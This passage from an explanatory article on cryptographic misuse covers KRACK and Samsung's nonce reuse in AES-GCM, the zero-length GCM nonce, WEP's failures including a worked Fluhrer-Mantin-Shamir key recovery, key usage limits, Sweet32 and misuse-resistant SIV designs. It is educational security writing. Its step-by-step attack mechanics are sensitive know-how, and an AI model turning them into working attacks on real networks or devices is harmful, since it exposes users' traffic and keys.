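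How much damage this does depends on the encryption protocol. Most networks used CCMP, which combines counter mode with a different kind of tag. An attacker can decrypt and replay CCMP packets but not forge them. The newer GCMP uses AES-GCM, so repeated nonces also reveal H. GCMP uses the same key in both directions, so the attacker can then forge packets to the device as well as from it. In 2017 manufacturers were only beginning to introduce GCMP, in a high-speed form of Wi-Fi. The easiest targets at the time were Linux and Android 6.0, because their Wi-Fi software erased the key from memory after installing it, as the standard suggested, and then installed an all-zero key the second time.

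Vanhoef reports that every Wi-Fi device was vulnerable to some variant of the attack. Windows and iOS violated the standard by ignoring the repeated third message, which protected them from the main variant but not from a related attack on the key for group traffic. Developers who followed the standard more closely left their devices more exposed, so it would be hard to blame them for the misuse.

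The attack does not reveal the session key, so it does not contradict the 2005 proof that the four-message exchange keeps that key secret. CCMP was also proven secure, provided that no nonce repeats under a key. Neither proof covered when or how often a device should install the key, and nonces repeated because devices installed the same key more than once. Manufacturers could fix the problem with software updates that make devices install a given key only once.

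### Samsung phones that let the caller choose

Samsung made a more direct mistake by letting other software on the phone choose the nonce. Many Android phones handle cryptographic keys in an isolated part of the processor that runs its own small operating system. Malicious software that takes over Android should be able to request the use of a key but never copy it. Android stores the keys, so the isolated part first encrypts each one under a wrapping key that never leaves the secure hardware. Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool (2022), in *Trust Dies in Darkness*, reverse-engineered this encryption from Samsung's compiled code.

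Samsung used AES-GCM to wrap keys. On the Galaxy S9, the wrapping key depended on a hardware secret and on values that an attacker in control of Android could set or reproduce, so the attacker could make the phone use the same wrapping key again. The secure program normally chose a random nonce, but if the request contained one, it used that instead.

Suppose the attacker wants a key K_A and can read its encrypted form E_A, along with the nonce stored next to it. The attacker asks the secure program to import another key K_B, which the attacker already knows, and supplies the same nonce. This gives a second ciphertext E_B with the same keystream, so

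E_A ⊕ E_B ⊕ K_B = K_A

This attack exploits keystream reuse, as in plain counter mode, and does not require the hash key H or Joux's attack. Samsung's program let the attacker choose nonces freely, as in Rogaway's game, but without the game's ban on repeats.

From the Galaxy S10 on, Samsung mixed 16 fresh random bytes into each wrapping key, so a repeated nonce was no longer used with the same key. But the program still supported an older storage format without those bytes, and callers could request it. An attacker could therefore make the phone store new keys in the weak format, though keys stored before the break-in stayed safe. Shakevsky and colleagues extracted keys from an S9, an S10 and an S21. On the S10, they also used an extracted key to log in to a demonstration website that relied on the phone's secure hardware instead of a password.

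Shakevsky and colleagues estimate that the two flaws affected over 100 million devices. The attacker must already have extensive control of Android, which is difficult to gain, but the secure hardware is meant to protect keys from such an attacker. The older Galaxy S8 was immune because its program ignored any nonce in the request. Samsung removed the option to supply a nonce in August 2021 and the old storage format that October. The researchers also suggest AES-GCM-SIV, a variant designed to withstand repeated nonces.

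### A nonce of no length

In August 2026, Shen described a way to expose H without repeating a nonce. GCM allows nonces of lengths other than 96 bits. For those, the sender runs the nonce through the polynomial calculation at H, without a mask, and uses the result as the first counter block instead of appending a counter to the nonce. *A Note on the Influence of a Zero Length Nonce on GCM* (Shen, 2026) examines what happens when the nonce is empty.

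An empty nonce has no blocks and a length of zero, so every coefficient is zero and so is the result. The sender encrypts this block of zeros to get the mask S. But H is also the encryption of a block of zeros, so S = H. For a one-block message without associated data, the tag becomes

T = C·H² ⊕ L·H ⊕ H

H is the only unknown, and this quadratic equation has at most two solutions. One message is enough to find them.

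NIST's standard rules out the empty nonce by requiring at least one bit, but ISO's standards do not. The ISO standard for GMAC, a version of GCM that only produces tags, sets no minimum length, and the one for GCM mentions a minimum only in a non-binding annex. A developer who uses the empty nonce once under a key follows the ISO rule that nonces must be distinct but still exposes the hash key H. The mistake is in the specification, which states the usage condition too weakly.

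Shen found several implementations that accept empty nonces but does not name them, to protect their users, and gives no example of a product that sends messages with an empty nonce in normal use. A program that passes an empty nonce by accident would probably do it every time, and would be vulnerable to Joux's attack from the second message on. The new attack matters more where an attacker can choose the nonce, as on Samsung's phones, because a check for repeated nonces would not block a single empty one.

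## How the WEP Wi-Fi standard misused the RC4 cipher

Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP) was the original encryption for Wi-Fi, part of the 802.11 wireless networking standard that the engineering association IEEE first published in 1997. The specification itself was flawed, so every product that followed it was insecure. WEP's designers wanted to stop eavesdropping and tampering and to keep outsiders off the network. In July 2001, Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner showed in *Intercepting Mobile Communications* that WEP achieved none of these goals, and they attributed the flaws to "misapplication of cryptographic primitives".

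### How WEP encrypted a packet

The devices on a WEP network normally shared one secret key, which someone had typed into each device. The standard set the key length at 40 bits because of US export rules. Many manufacturers also offered 104-bit keys, which they advertised as 128-bit by counting the 24 public bits of the IV.

To send a packet, a device did the following:

1. It computed a 32-bit checksum of the message, called CRC-32, and appended it. CRC-32 uses no key, and engineers designed it to detect transmission errors.
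2. It chose a 24-bit IV and put it in front of the secret key.
3. It used the IV and key together as the key for RC4, a cipher that Ron Rivest designed in 1987, to produce a keystream.
4. It XORed the keystream with the message and checksum, and sent the result along with the unencrypted IV.

The receiver read the IV, produced the same keystream, decrypted the packet and verified the checksum.

Radio links lose packets, so a receiver must be able to decrypt each one without the others. WEP therefore restarted RC4 for every packet. RC4 has no separate input for a nonce, so the designers made the IV part of the key.

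### IVs that were bound to repeat

Repeating an IV under the same secret key repeats the keystream, just as repeating a nonce does in counter mode. There are only 2²⁴ IVs, or about 16.8 million. If devices choose them at random, the probability that q packets all have different IVs is approximately

e^(−q²/2²⁵)

When IVs are chosen at random, the probability that none has repeated falls to one half at q = √(2²⁵ × ln 2), or about 4,800 packets. The number is so small because 4,800 packets form about 11.5 million pairs, any of which could share an IV.

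Choosing IVs with a counter postpones the first repeat, but the counter soon runs out of values. Borisov and colleagues calculated that an access point sending 1,500-byte packets at 5 megabits per second would use every IV in less than half a day. At that rate, randomly chosen IVs would have about an even chance of repeating within 12 seconds, or 4,800 packets. Once the counter ran out, only a new secret key would prevent repeats. Someone had to enter that key on every device, so the researchers expected networks to keep the same key for months.

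Manufacturers made IV reuse more common. The plug-in laptop cards that Borisov and colleagues examined reset the IV counter to zero whenever a user inserted them, so all the users of a network kept reusing the same low IVs. This still complied with the standard, which recommended but did not require a new IV for each packet.

An attacker can also save the keystream from every packet whose contents they know. A table of 1,500-byte keystreams for all 2²⁴ IVs would take about 25 gigabytes. With this table, the attacker could read all the network's traffic without finding the key, and a longer key would not make the table larger.

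### A checksum that an attacker could correct

CRC-32 is good at catching accidental errors, but it can't detect deliberate changes, because an attacker can work out how a change to the message affects the checksum. For example, a three-bit checksum for four-bit messages could assign the patterns 101, 111, 110 and 011 to the four bit positions and XOR the patterns for the positions that contain a 1. The message 1001 would then have the checksum 101 ⊕ 011 = 110. Flipping the second bit of a message XORs its checksum with 111, whatever the other bits are.

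| | Message | Checksum |
|---|---|---|
| Original plaintext | 1001 | 110 |
| Keystream | 0110 | 101 |
| Ciphertext | 1111 | 011 |
| Attacker's change | 0100 | 111 |
| Changed ciphertext | 1011 | 100 |
| What the receiver decrypts | 1101 | 001 |

The checksum of 1101 is indeed 001, so the receiver accepts the altered message. The attacker needed neither the key nor the original message. CRC-32 works the same way except for a constant that depends only on the message's length, which an attacker can easily allow for.

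Borisov and colleagues used this to make the access point decrypt packets for the attacker. The attacker captures a packet and changes its destination to an internet address they control. This requires knowing or guessing the original address and adjusting another checksum in the packet's header to match. The access point then decrypts the packet, as it does for all traffic leaving the wireless network, and forwards it to the attacker.

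WEP's login procedure let an eavesdropper authenticate without knowing the key. The access point sent a device 128 random bytes unencrypted, and the device proved that it knew the key by returning them encrypted. An eavesdropper could XOR the two versions to get a keystream, then use it with the same IV to answer any later challenge. Receivers had to accept the repeated IV because the standard allowed reuse.

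An authentication tag would have prevented the tampering. In using CRC-32 instead, the committee chose a primitive that did not suit the job.

### How related keys expose RC4's key schedule

The most damaging attack recovers the secret key. It works because WEP's RC4 keys differed only in their first three bytes, which were public.

RC4 begins with a list S that holds the numbers 0 to 255 in order. The key schedule, the procedure that prepares a cipher from its key, then shuffles the list in 256 steps. At step i, it adds S[i] and the next key byte to a running total j, then swaps S[i] with S[j]. It returns to the first key byte after using the last. All sums are modulo 256.

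In August 2001 Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir (2001), in *Weaknesses in the Key Scheduling Algorithm of RC4*, showed that certain IVs make this shuffle reveal a secret byte. For the first secret byte, the simplest weak IVs consist of 3, 255 and any third byte X. Gasarch, in *Example an Attack on RC4*, traces the steps for such an IV. With X = 100 and a first secret byte of 77, they are:

| Step | Key byte | j | S[0] | S[1] | S[2] | S[3] |
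|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| i = 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| i = 1 | 255 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| i = 2 | 100 | 105 | 3 | 0 | 105 | 1 |
| i = 3 | 77 (secret) | 183 | 3 | 0 | 105 | 183 |

S[3] is now 183, which is the sum of X, 6 and the secret byte. The remaining 252 steps may move this value, but i has already passed positions 0, 1 and 3, so only j can change them. If j behaves like a random number, it misses all three positions with probability (253/256)²⁵², or about 5 percent.

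If S[0], S[1] and S[3] stay unchanged, the first keystream byte reveals the secret byte. RC4 sets i to 1 and adds S[1], which is 0, to j, which also starts at 0. It then swaps S[1] with S[0], adds them to get 3, and outputs S[3], which is 183. The attacker subtracts 106 and gets the secret byte, 77.

The attacker had to know the first byte of a message to recover the first byte of the keystream. On most networks the attacker could predict the message byte, because nearly every packet began with the same header byte, 0xAA.

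The calculation gives the wrong answer about 95 percent of the time, so a single packet proves little. But the wrong answers are spread over all 256 possible values, so over many packets the right one comes up more often than any other. The attacker therefore counts the result from each packet with a weak IV as a vote. With 60 votes, the true byte should get about three on average, and any other value about 0.2. Fluhrer and colleagues estimated that 60 votes would identify the byte more than half the time.

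Once the attacker knows the first secret byte, they can calculate one more step of the shuffle and look for the second byte with IVs that begin 4, 255, then the third with IVs that begin 5, 255, and so on. This makes long keys nearly as easy to break as short ones. The attacker has to find 13 bytes for a 104-bit key and five for a 40-bit key, whereas trying every 104-bit key would take 2⁶⁴ times as long as trying every 40-bit key.

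### Recovering keys from real networks

Fluhrer and colleagues had not tried their attack on a real network. Later in 2001, Stubblefield, Ioannidis and Rubin recovered the 104-bit key of a working network, with its administrator's permission, and described the attack in *Using the Fluhrer, Mantin, and Shamir Attack to Break WEP*. They used a $100 wireless card and needed less than a week, including the card's delivery. The basic attack required five to six million packets, which they could collect in a few hours on a partly loaded network.

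They then cut the number to about one million by using many more kinds of weak IV and exploiting people's choice of keys. The cards they tested used the letters of a typed password directly as key bytes, so when several values had equal votes, the program tried letters and digits first. It checked complete keys by decrypting a packet and seeing whether the CRC-32 checksum was correct.

A manufacturer could have tried to block the attack by skipping weak IVs, though this would have made the supply of IVs even smaller. Later attacks would have defeated this precaution. *Breaking 104 Bit WEP in Less Than 60 Seconds* (Tews, Weinmann and Pyshkin, 2007) describes an attack that works with arbitrary IVs and recovers a 104-bit key half the time from fewer than 40,000 packets, or 95 percent of the time from 85,000. An attacker could generate enough traffic within a minute by sending captured packets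 back into the network. Tews told The Register (2007) that the computation took about three seconds. *Smashing WEP in A Passive Attack* describes an improved attack that also injects packets and needs 22,500 of them for a 50 percent chance of success.

### Why SSL escaped

Fluhrer and colleagues named RC4's key schedule in their paper's title, which raises the question of whether the fault lay in RC4 itself or in how WEP used it. The best evidence that misuse made this attack possible is that SSL, the predecessor of TLS, also used RC4 and was not vulnerable to it.

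In September 1995, Roos reported on Usenet that the first keystream byte sometimes depends strongly on a few key bytes (*Weak Keys in RC4*, 1995). He advised developers to discard the start of the keystream and to avoid keys with a simple mathematical relation to one another. Four days later, David Wagner, who went on to help expose WEP's other flaws, replied with an attack on keys that begin with bytes the attacker controls. His example key began with the bytes 10 and 255, the same pattern as the weak IVs identified in 2001.

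Wagner had been studying a simplified version of SSL. In the export version of the real protocol, most of the bytes that went into the key were public, compared with three in WEP, but SSL hashed the public and secret bytes together and gave RC4 the result. Hashing removes any usable relation between the keys, so an attacker who sees the public bytes does not know how the shuffle begins. Wagner wrote, "Thank god SSL hashes before using RC4". Stubblefield and colleagues note that SSL also continued the same keystream from one packet to the next, so it did not need a new RC4 key for every packet.

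RC4 therefore required keys that looked random and unrelated, and cryptographers had published both the danger and a remedy before WEP became a standard. It is less clear that the committee should have known this. Wagner called his own attack "of very limited practical interest", and in July 2001, a month before the key-recovery attack appeared, he and his co-authors still thought that attacking RC4 directly was "probably hopeless". The committee had less excuse for the short IV and the checksum, because cryptographers had long known that repeating a keystream was dangerous and that a CRC did not prevent tampering.

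### RC4's own weaknesses

RC4 is weak even with random, unrelated keys. In 2001, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir found that its second keystream byte is zero about twice as often as it should be. If a program encrypts the same secret, such as a login cookie, at the same position in many keystreams, an attacker can use such biases to infer the secret from the most common ciphertext bytes.

By 2013 researchers could do this against TLS with 2²⁶ sessions or 13 × 2³⁰ (about 14 billion) encryptions. *Prohibiting RC4 Cipher Suites* (Popov, 2015), an internet standard, described these attacks as close to practical and banned RC4 from all versions of TLS. Even developers who had used RC4 exactly as SSL's designers intended had to replace it, because the flaw was in the cipher itself.

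Even so, WEP's failure came from its design rather than from RC4. The TLS attack needed about 350,000 times as many encryptions as the 2007 attack on WEP needed packets, and it recovered a repeated message, not the key. A stronger cipher might have prevented the key recovery, but WEP would still have had repeated keystreams and a useless checksum.

### An error that correct products inherited

Borisov and colleagues write that "no compliant implementation can avoid" the IV's length. A device with longer IVs or a proper authentication tag could not have communicated with other companies' products. Some cards resisted the attack of Fluhrer and colleagues by alternating between two IVs, but they therefore reused a keystream every other packet. The committee that wrote the standard was responsible for the misuse, and neither careful programming nor a well-chosen password could correct it.

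Borisov and colleagues think public review would almost certainly have caught many of the flaws. Anyone could buy the standard, but a copy cost hundreds of dollars, and the committee did not invite cryptographers to examine the design before adopting it. Borisov and colleagues also point to habits that work well in network engineering but are dangerous in security, such as treating each packet independently and accepting whatever other devices send.

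Millions of devices already contained WEP hardware, so correcting the standard took longer than patching a program. The industry's interim replacement, WPA, appeared in 2003 and kept RC4 so it could run on many of those devices. It lengthened the IV to 48 bits, mixed the IV thoroughly with the key before starting RC4, and added a keyed integrity check. WPA2 then replaced RC4 with AES.

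## Limits on how much one key may protect

A key's usage limit is the largest number of messages or bytes that it may safely protect. WEP networks could run out of IVs within hours. AES-GCM has far more nonces than any sender could use, but even a sender who never repeats one must eventually change the key, because each message slightly weakens the guarantee for all the others under that key. Developers can exceed the limit by leaving a connection open, even if every library call is correct.

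### Why security declines with use

In counter mode, as Rogaway's bound reflects, keystream blocks under one key never repeat, whereas random blocks occasionally would. An attacker who knows part of a message can work out the keystream blocks that encrypted it. None of those blocks can appear elsewhere in the keystream, so each one rules out one value for every unknown plaintext block. With 4-bit blocks there are 16 possible values, so an attacker who knows 12 keystream blocks has four candidates left for the next plaintext block. With AES there are 2¹²⁸ values, and ruling out a few billion of them achieves almost nothing.

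The bound for AES-GCM also grows with the square of the number of blocks. Günther, Thomson and Wood (2026), in *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms*, give the bound

advantage ≤ (s + q + 1)²/2¹²⁹

Here s is the total length of all plaintexts and associated data in 128-bit blocks, and q is the number of messages. The q term counts the extra block AES encrypts per message for the tag's mask, and the 1 counts the block it encrypts once per key for H.

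A sender who picks 96-bit nonces at random faces a separate limit. Among 2³² messages there are about 2⁶³ pairs of nonces, and each pair matches with probability 2⁻⁹⁶, so the chance of a repeat is about 2⁻³³, or one in 8.6 billion. NIST tolerates a chance of at most 2⁻³², and its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) gives the resulting limit as 2³² messages per key. A server that sends ten million messages a second reaches that limit in about seven minutes.

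TLS 1.3 builds its nonces from a counter, so only the first kind of limit applies. *Limits on Key Usage*, a section of the 2018 TLS 1.3 standard, allows 2^24.5 (about 24 million) full-size records with AES-GCM. Each holds 2^14 bytes, so the limit is 2^38.5 bytes, or about 390 GB. A link running at 10 gigabits per second sends that in just over five minutes. At that point s is about 2^34.5 blocks, and the bound on the attacker's advantage is 2^69/2^129 = 2^-60, roughly one in a billion billion. The bound rises gradually past the limit. After ten times as much data, it is 100 times larger but still tiny.

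### The limits in current standards

QUIC, a transport protocol that carries the newest version of HTTP, takes its keys from a TLS 1.3 handshake but has its own limits on their use. The IETF's RFC 9001 requires each endpoint to count the packets it encrypts and to change keys before reaching a limit. TLS closes the connection after receiving one record with an invalid tag, but QUIC ignores a packet with an invalid tag and carries on, so a forger can keep trying. Each endpoint must therefore also count these failures and close the connection if they reach a separate limit.

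The table lists these limits alongside examples from the draft that Günther and colleagues wrote for the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), the IETF's research counterpart. Version 13 of the draft, from September 2026, is awaiting action by the IRTF's chair. The table also includes ChaCha20-Poly1305, the main alternative to AES-GCM.

| Limit | AES-GCM | ChaCha20-Poly1305 |
|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3: full-size records per key | 2^24.5 | None in practice |
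| QUIC: packets per key | 2²³ | None in practice |
| QUIC: failed forgeries per connection | 2⁵² | 2³⁶ |
| IRTF example, one key: messages | 2^32.5 | None |
| IRTF example, one key: forgery attempts | 2⁶⁴ | 2⁴⁶ |
| IRTF example, many keys: messages in total | 2⁴² | 2¹⁰⁰ |
| IRTF example, many keys: forgery attempts in total | 2⁴² | 2⁴⁶ |

ChaCha20's output blocks can repeat, as random blocks can, so confidentiality does not weaken with the amount of data encrypted under one key the way it does with AES-GCM. But ChaCha20-Poly1305 has stricter limits on forgery attempts. After v attempts with messages of at most L blocks, a forger succeeds with probability at most v(L + 1)/2¹⁰³ against ChaCha20-Poly1305 and 2v(L + 1)/2¹²⁸ against AES-GCM.

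The draft's limit of 2^32.5 messages is about 724 times QUIC's limit of 2²³ packets, although both are for AES-GCM under one key. The IETF allowed for packets of 64 kilobytes, while the draft's example uses messages of about 1,500 bytes, which accounts for a factor of 32. The IETF also aimed to keep the attacker's advantage to at most 2⁻⁵⁷, while the example uses a target of 2⁻⁵⁰, which accounts for a factor of about 11. The remaining factor of two comes from a looser bound. Günther and colleagues stress that their figures only illustrate the formulas and that each application has to choose its own target.

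Changing keys helps because the bound grows with the square of the traffic under each key. If a sender divides S blocks evenly among u keys, each key contributes about (S/u)²/2¹²⁹, for a total of about S²/(u·2¹²⁹), or 1/u of the bound for a single key. But an attacker who needs to break only one of the keys has u chances, so a new key does not reset the risk to zero. The draft therefore forbids using the single-key figures for a connection that changes keys. Its example for many keys allows 2⁶⁹/B messages in total, where B is the largest number of blocks that any one key encrypts. The 2⁴² in the table assumes about a million messages per key, which makes B = 2²⁷.

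The telecoms company Ericsson thinks the TLS and QUIC limits are stricter than they need to be. They restrict an attacker's ability to tell ciphertext from noise, which is much easier than reading a message. Ericsson's *Comments on NIST SP 800-38D* (2025) estimate that an attacker can learn at most σ²/(2¹²⁸ × ln 4) bits about the plaintext from σ blocks in counter mode. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI allows 2⁵⁹ blocks per key, which could reveal no more than 0.0007 bits. QUIC allows 2²³ packets of up to 2¹² blocks, or 2³⁵ blocks, which could reveal about 2⁻⁵⁸ bits. (Ericsson gives QUIC's limit as 2³¹ blocks, which does not match the standard's calculation.)

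Ericsson asked NIST to forbid random nonces under a fixed key altogether, because a single repeated nonce can expose whole messages and let an attacker forge others. Drawing too many random nonces is therefore a more serious violation than encrypting too many blocks with AES, since it risks a sudden and serious loss of security rather than a small reduction in a very large margin.

### Sweet32

The margin is much smaller for older ciphers with 64-bit blocks, such as 3DES and Blowfish. For a cipher with n-bit blocks, matches between blocks become likely at around 2^(n/2) blocks, which is called the birthday bound. This is 256 exabytes of data for AES, but only 32 GB for a 64-bit cipher. Bhargavan and Leurent (2016) showed in *On the Practical (In-)Security of 64-bit Block Ciphers* that attackers could exploit these matches in real protocols, and named the attack Sweet32.

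It targets CBC mode, in which the sender XORs each plaintext block M with the previous ciphertext block C before encrypting it. If ciphertext blocks i and j are equal, the inputs to the cipher must also have been equal:

Mᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁ = Mⱼ ⊕ Cⱼ₋₁

Mᵢ ⊕ Mⱼ = Cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Cⱼ₋₁

The attacker can read both ciphertext blocks on the right, so one match reveals the XOR of two plaintext blocks. An attacker who knows one of these plaintext blocks can compute the other.

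To produce enough matches, the attacker runs a script in the victim's browser that keeps sending requests to a website. The browser attaches the same secret to each request, and the rest is predictable. The attacker records the encrypted traffic and waits for a secret block to match a known one. Bhargavan and Leurent needed about 785 GB of traffic, which should contain a few hundred matches, most of them useless. They recovered a 16-byte login token in 19 hours from a connection through OpenVPN, which used Blowfish by default, and a 16-byte session cookie in 38 hours from an HTTPS connection that used 3DES.

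Cryptographers had known about these matches for decades, but the official advice was poor. The standards body ISO had written that a cipher was safe for up to 2^(n/2) blocks per key, although the chance of a match is about 39 percent by then. In one of the researchers' calculations, changing keys at that point would only raise the amount of data an attacker needs from 256 GB to 4 TB. Changing keys after every megabyte would let the two ends exchange a petabyte before matches became a significant danger.

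According to Bhargavan and Leurent, TLS libraries and browsers did not change keys at all. The standards for SSH, which is used to log in to remote computers, recommended changing keys after every gigabyte, but many popular SSH programs did not do this. OpenVPN changed keys every hour in one mode and never in another. At the speed of the demonstration, an hour's traffic would have been about 41 GB, which is more than the birthday bound.

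Only 1 to 2 percent of HTTPS connections used 3DES. Bhargavan and Leurent tested 11,483 servers of popular websites and found 72, or 0.6 percent, that chose 3DES with a modern browser and also accepted at least 800,000 requests on one connection. Apache and Nginx, two common web servers, closed a connection after 100 requests by default, which happened to block the attack. After the disclosure, the developers of the main TLS libraries, browsers and OpenVPN began disabling the old ciphers or limiting how much data could be encrypted under one key.

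The Sweet32 attack would need about 2³² times as many blocks against AES in CBC mode, each twice as long, for a total of nearly 7 zettabytes. AES-GCM uses counter mode, which is harder still to attack because matching ciphertext blocks don't directly reveal plaintext. Sweet32 is therefore weak evidence that anyone could exploit an exceeded limit in AES-GCM, though it is good evidence that developers ignore usage limits.

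### Who does the counting

TLS 1.2 has no message for changing keys during a connection. As *Quantum-Safe integration of TLS in SDN networks* (2025) explains, the two ends must do a new handshake instead. TLS 1.3 introduced KeyUpdate, a short message that either end can send at any time after the handshake. The sender encrypts it under the old key and everything after it under a new key, which both ends derive from a secret they already share. The 2018 standard only recommended a key update before a key reached its limit. Its replacement, the IETF's *RFC 9846* (2026), makes the update mandatory and caps the number of KeyUpdate messages.

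Developers who use rustls, a TLS library written in Rust, normally don't have to count records themselves, because the library does it and changes keys or reports an error near the limit. Its source code, in a copy that Servo hosts, has limits of 2²⁴ records for TLS and 2²³ packets for QUIC with AES-GCM. But if an app hands encryption over to the operating system's kernel, rustls can no longer count the records, and the app developer has to do it.

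Amazon's s2n-tls library also has a built-in record limit, as its test file *s2n_key_update_test.c* shows. Java's TLS code asks the other end for new keys after receiving a certain amount of data. According to an OpenJDK bug report, still listed as unresolved, the code repeats its check after roughly every record, even though much more data may arrive before the other end responds. An early design for Mozilla's NSS library counted records and broke the connection at the limit; its developer considered this less risky than changing keys.

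OpenSSL's *SSL_key_update* manual page, by contrast, describes a function for the application to call. Most TLS and QUIC libraries also rely on the application to start a key update, and some provide no function for it, according to *Securing the Long Haul*, a talk at an OpenSSL conference (Rosomakho, 2025). A developer who has never heard of usage limits will not call the function, and one whose library lacks it can get new keys only by reconnecting.

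Sending a key update can also break the connection. Google tried it in Chrome, apparently in early 2019, and Langley reported that it "went poorly". HAProxy and older versions of NGINX wrongly treated the message as a forbidden attempt to renegotiate and dropped the connection. OpenSSL 1.1.1a accepted only 32 key updates per connection and treated the next as a fatal error. A sender that updated only at the TLS limit would have sent more than 12 terabytes before reaching that cap, but one that updated often as a precaution could have reached it much sooner.

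Ordinary browsing rarely comes near the limits. Long-lived connections are most at risk, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which Rosomakho says can stay open for weeks and carry terabytes. One terabyte is more than twice the TLS 1.3 limit for AES-GCM. The VPN protocol WireGuard avoids the problem by changing keys every two minutes, however much data has passed, so neither the user nor an app developer has to track how much data each key has protected.

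There appears to be no broad measurement of how often deployed systems exceed their limits. *An Analysis of QUIC Connection Migration in the Wild* (Buchet, 2024) reports an internet scan for a different QUIC feature. *A Quic(k) Security Overview* (2023) compared QUIC implementations with the standards' security recommendations but left out TLS. A scan for exceeded limits would also have to transfer a lot of data. The search for repeated AES-GCM nonces needed at most 100 records from each server, but testing whether a server respects the TLS 1.3 limit means downloading about 390 GB from it, or nearly 4 petabytes for 10,000 servers.

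Designers sometimes leave deployers to track how much each key is used. Krishnamoorthy and Nandha (2026), in *Replay-Protected Authenticated Encryption for CAN FD with Ascon-AEAD128 and Flash-Persisted Freshness*, describe a prototype that uses Ascon-AEAD128 to encrypt messages between a vehicle's electronic control units. This NIST standard for small devices allows 2⁵⁴ bytes and 2⁹⁶ failed decryptions per key. The prototype stores its nonce counter so that a power cut cannot cause a repeat, but it does not track key usage. Krishnamoorthy and Nandha write that a deployment must track usage and change the key before it reaches either limit.

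The omission is fairly harmless here because reaching the data limit would take about 38 years even at 100,000 messages a second, which is more than the vehicle network can carry. At the road-driving test's rate of 100 messages a second, it would take about 38,000 years. The same omission would matter far more in a system that used AES-GCM with random nonces at high speed.

### NIST's revision of GCM

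Operators of such high-speed systems have asked for higher limits. NIST reported in January 2025 that participants at two recent workshops had called the limit of 2³² messages per key with random nonces a significant problem because it forces busy applications to change keys often.

Keeping each key within its limit is difficult in large storage systems. In *Hazel*, Chrapek, Orenbach and colleagues (2025) describe arrays of drives that hold a petabyte and serve many machines. The machines would have to agree on how many writes each key had protected, record which key encrypted which block, and distribute new keys securely. The researchers calculate that AES-GCM with random nonces can protect only 64.1 GB per key, but this assumes that each nonce covers a single 16-byte block. If each nonce covers a typical 4,096-byte storage sector, 2³² writes come to 17.6 TB, and overwriting a petabyte once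 would still take about 57 keys. Chrapek and colleagues avoid random nonces by giving each machine its own range of counter values, enough for a terabyte at a time.

The January 2025 call proposed two remedies. One was a version of GCM for a cipher with 256-bit blocks, which would have room for longer nonces. The other was to derive a fresh key and nonce for each message from a longer random value. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), published in June, develops the first idea under the name wGCM, which would use 192-bit nonces and Rijndael-256, a variant of AES with 256-bit blocks. NIST suggests a limit of 2⁶⁴ messages per key, which would keep the chance of a repeated random nonce at or below 2⁻⁶⁴.

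NIST also asked whether wGCM should compute its tags with one 256-bit polynomial or two 128-bit ones. Using two would be faster but would require much lower usage limits. NIST plans to drop tags shorter than 96 bits from GCM itself. The comment period closed on 31 July 2026, and NIST intended to write the first full draft afterwards.

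## Schemes built to survive misuse

The wider cipher that NIST has proposed would make accidental repeats of random nonces much rarer, but it would not help a developer whose code passes the same nonce every time. A misuse-resistant scheme would help because repeating a nonce reveals very little, though the sender should still supply a fresh one for each message. Some designers have built similar protection into signatures, and others have more modestly made nonces easier to keep distinct.

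### The SIV construction

The idea arose because standards bodies wanted to "wrap" keys, or encrypt one key under another, without a nonce. *Deterministic Authenticated-Encryption* (Rogaway and Shrimpton, 2007; full version of a 2006 conference paper) noted that nobody had defined what such a scheme should achieve or proved one secure. The paper proposed SIV (synthetic initialization vector) and showed that it also handles repeated nonces.

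SIV uses two keys:

1. The sender applies a keyed function, under the first key, to the associated data, the nonce and the whole message. The result, V, typically has 128 bits and looks random to anyone without the key.
2. The sender encrypts the message in counter mode under the second key, with V as the starting value.
3. The sender transmits V along with the ciphertext.

The receiver decrypts the message using V, recomputes V from the plaintext and rejects the message if the two values differ. V is both the starting value for encryption and the authentication tag.

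If the sender repeats a nonce with a different message, V still changes. In the earlier example with the letters H and N, the second message would get an unrelated keystream byte, say 0x31, instead of reusing 0x9A, so its ciphertext byte would be 0x7F. XORing that with the first ciphertext byte, 0xD2, gives 0xAD instead of 0x06, which doesn't help an eavesdropper.

Leaving aside a tiny chance of coincidence, V repeats only if the nonce, the associated data and the message are all the same. The whole ciphertext is then identical, so an eavesdropper learns that the sender has sent the same message again. This matters most for short, predictable messages. If an alarm system reports "open" or "closed" under a fixed nonce, someone who watches the door once can read every later report. An attacker who can get the sender to encrypt chosen messages under that nonce can also test guesses at a message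 such as a four-digit PIN, which has only 10,000 possible values. But the attacker can no longer compare two different messages or forge new ones.

Rogaway and Shrimpton made this precise by changing the rules of Rogaway's game. The attacker may repeat nonces and submit ciphertexts for decryption. The box either encrypts and decrypts properly, or returns random bits for every message and rejects every ciphertext. The attacker may not submit exactly the same input twice or ask for the decryption of a ciphertext the box produced. None of the authenticated encryption schemes proposed by then was secure under these rules.

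For SIV, Rogaway and Shrimpton proved that an attacker's advantage after q queries is at most the sum of three terms: the advantage against the keyed function, the advantage against counter mode with random starting values, and q/2¹²⁸. The last term, which is 2⁻⁸⁸ when q = 2⁴⁰, covers forgery, because an attacker who alters a ciphertext must match the 128-bit tag V by chance. If both parts of SIV use AES, the first two terms grow with the square of the number of blocks, so the key still has a usage limit.

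### AES-GCM-SIV

*Synthetic Initialization Vector (SIV) Authenticated Encryption Using the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (RFC Editor, 2008) describes a version of SIV for AES that can be used with or without a nonce. *AES-GCM-SIV* (Gueron, Langley and Lindell, 2019) describes a faster and better-known descendant, which adapts the idea to the processor instructions that speed up AES-GCM.

The sender encrypts a few blocks made of the nonce and a small counter to get two new keys for that nonce. The sender uses the first key to evaluate a polynomial whose coefficients are the blocks of associated data and plaintext, much as in AES-GCM, then XORs the nonce into the result and encrypts it under the second key to get the tag. The tag also supplies the starting block for counter mode.

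Joux's attack fails here because the scheme puts the polynomial's value through AES instead of adding a mask that an attacker could cancel. XORing two AES outputs reveals nothing useful about that value. If Samsung had used this scheme to wrap keys, an attacker who supplied an old nonce would have learned only whether two wrapped keys were identical.

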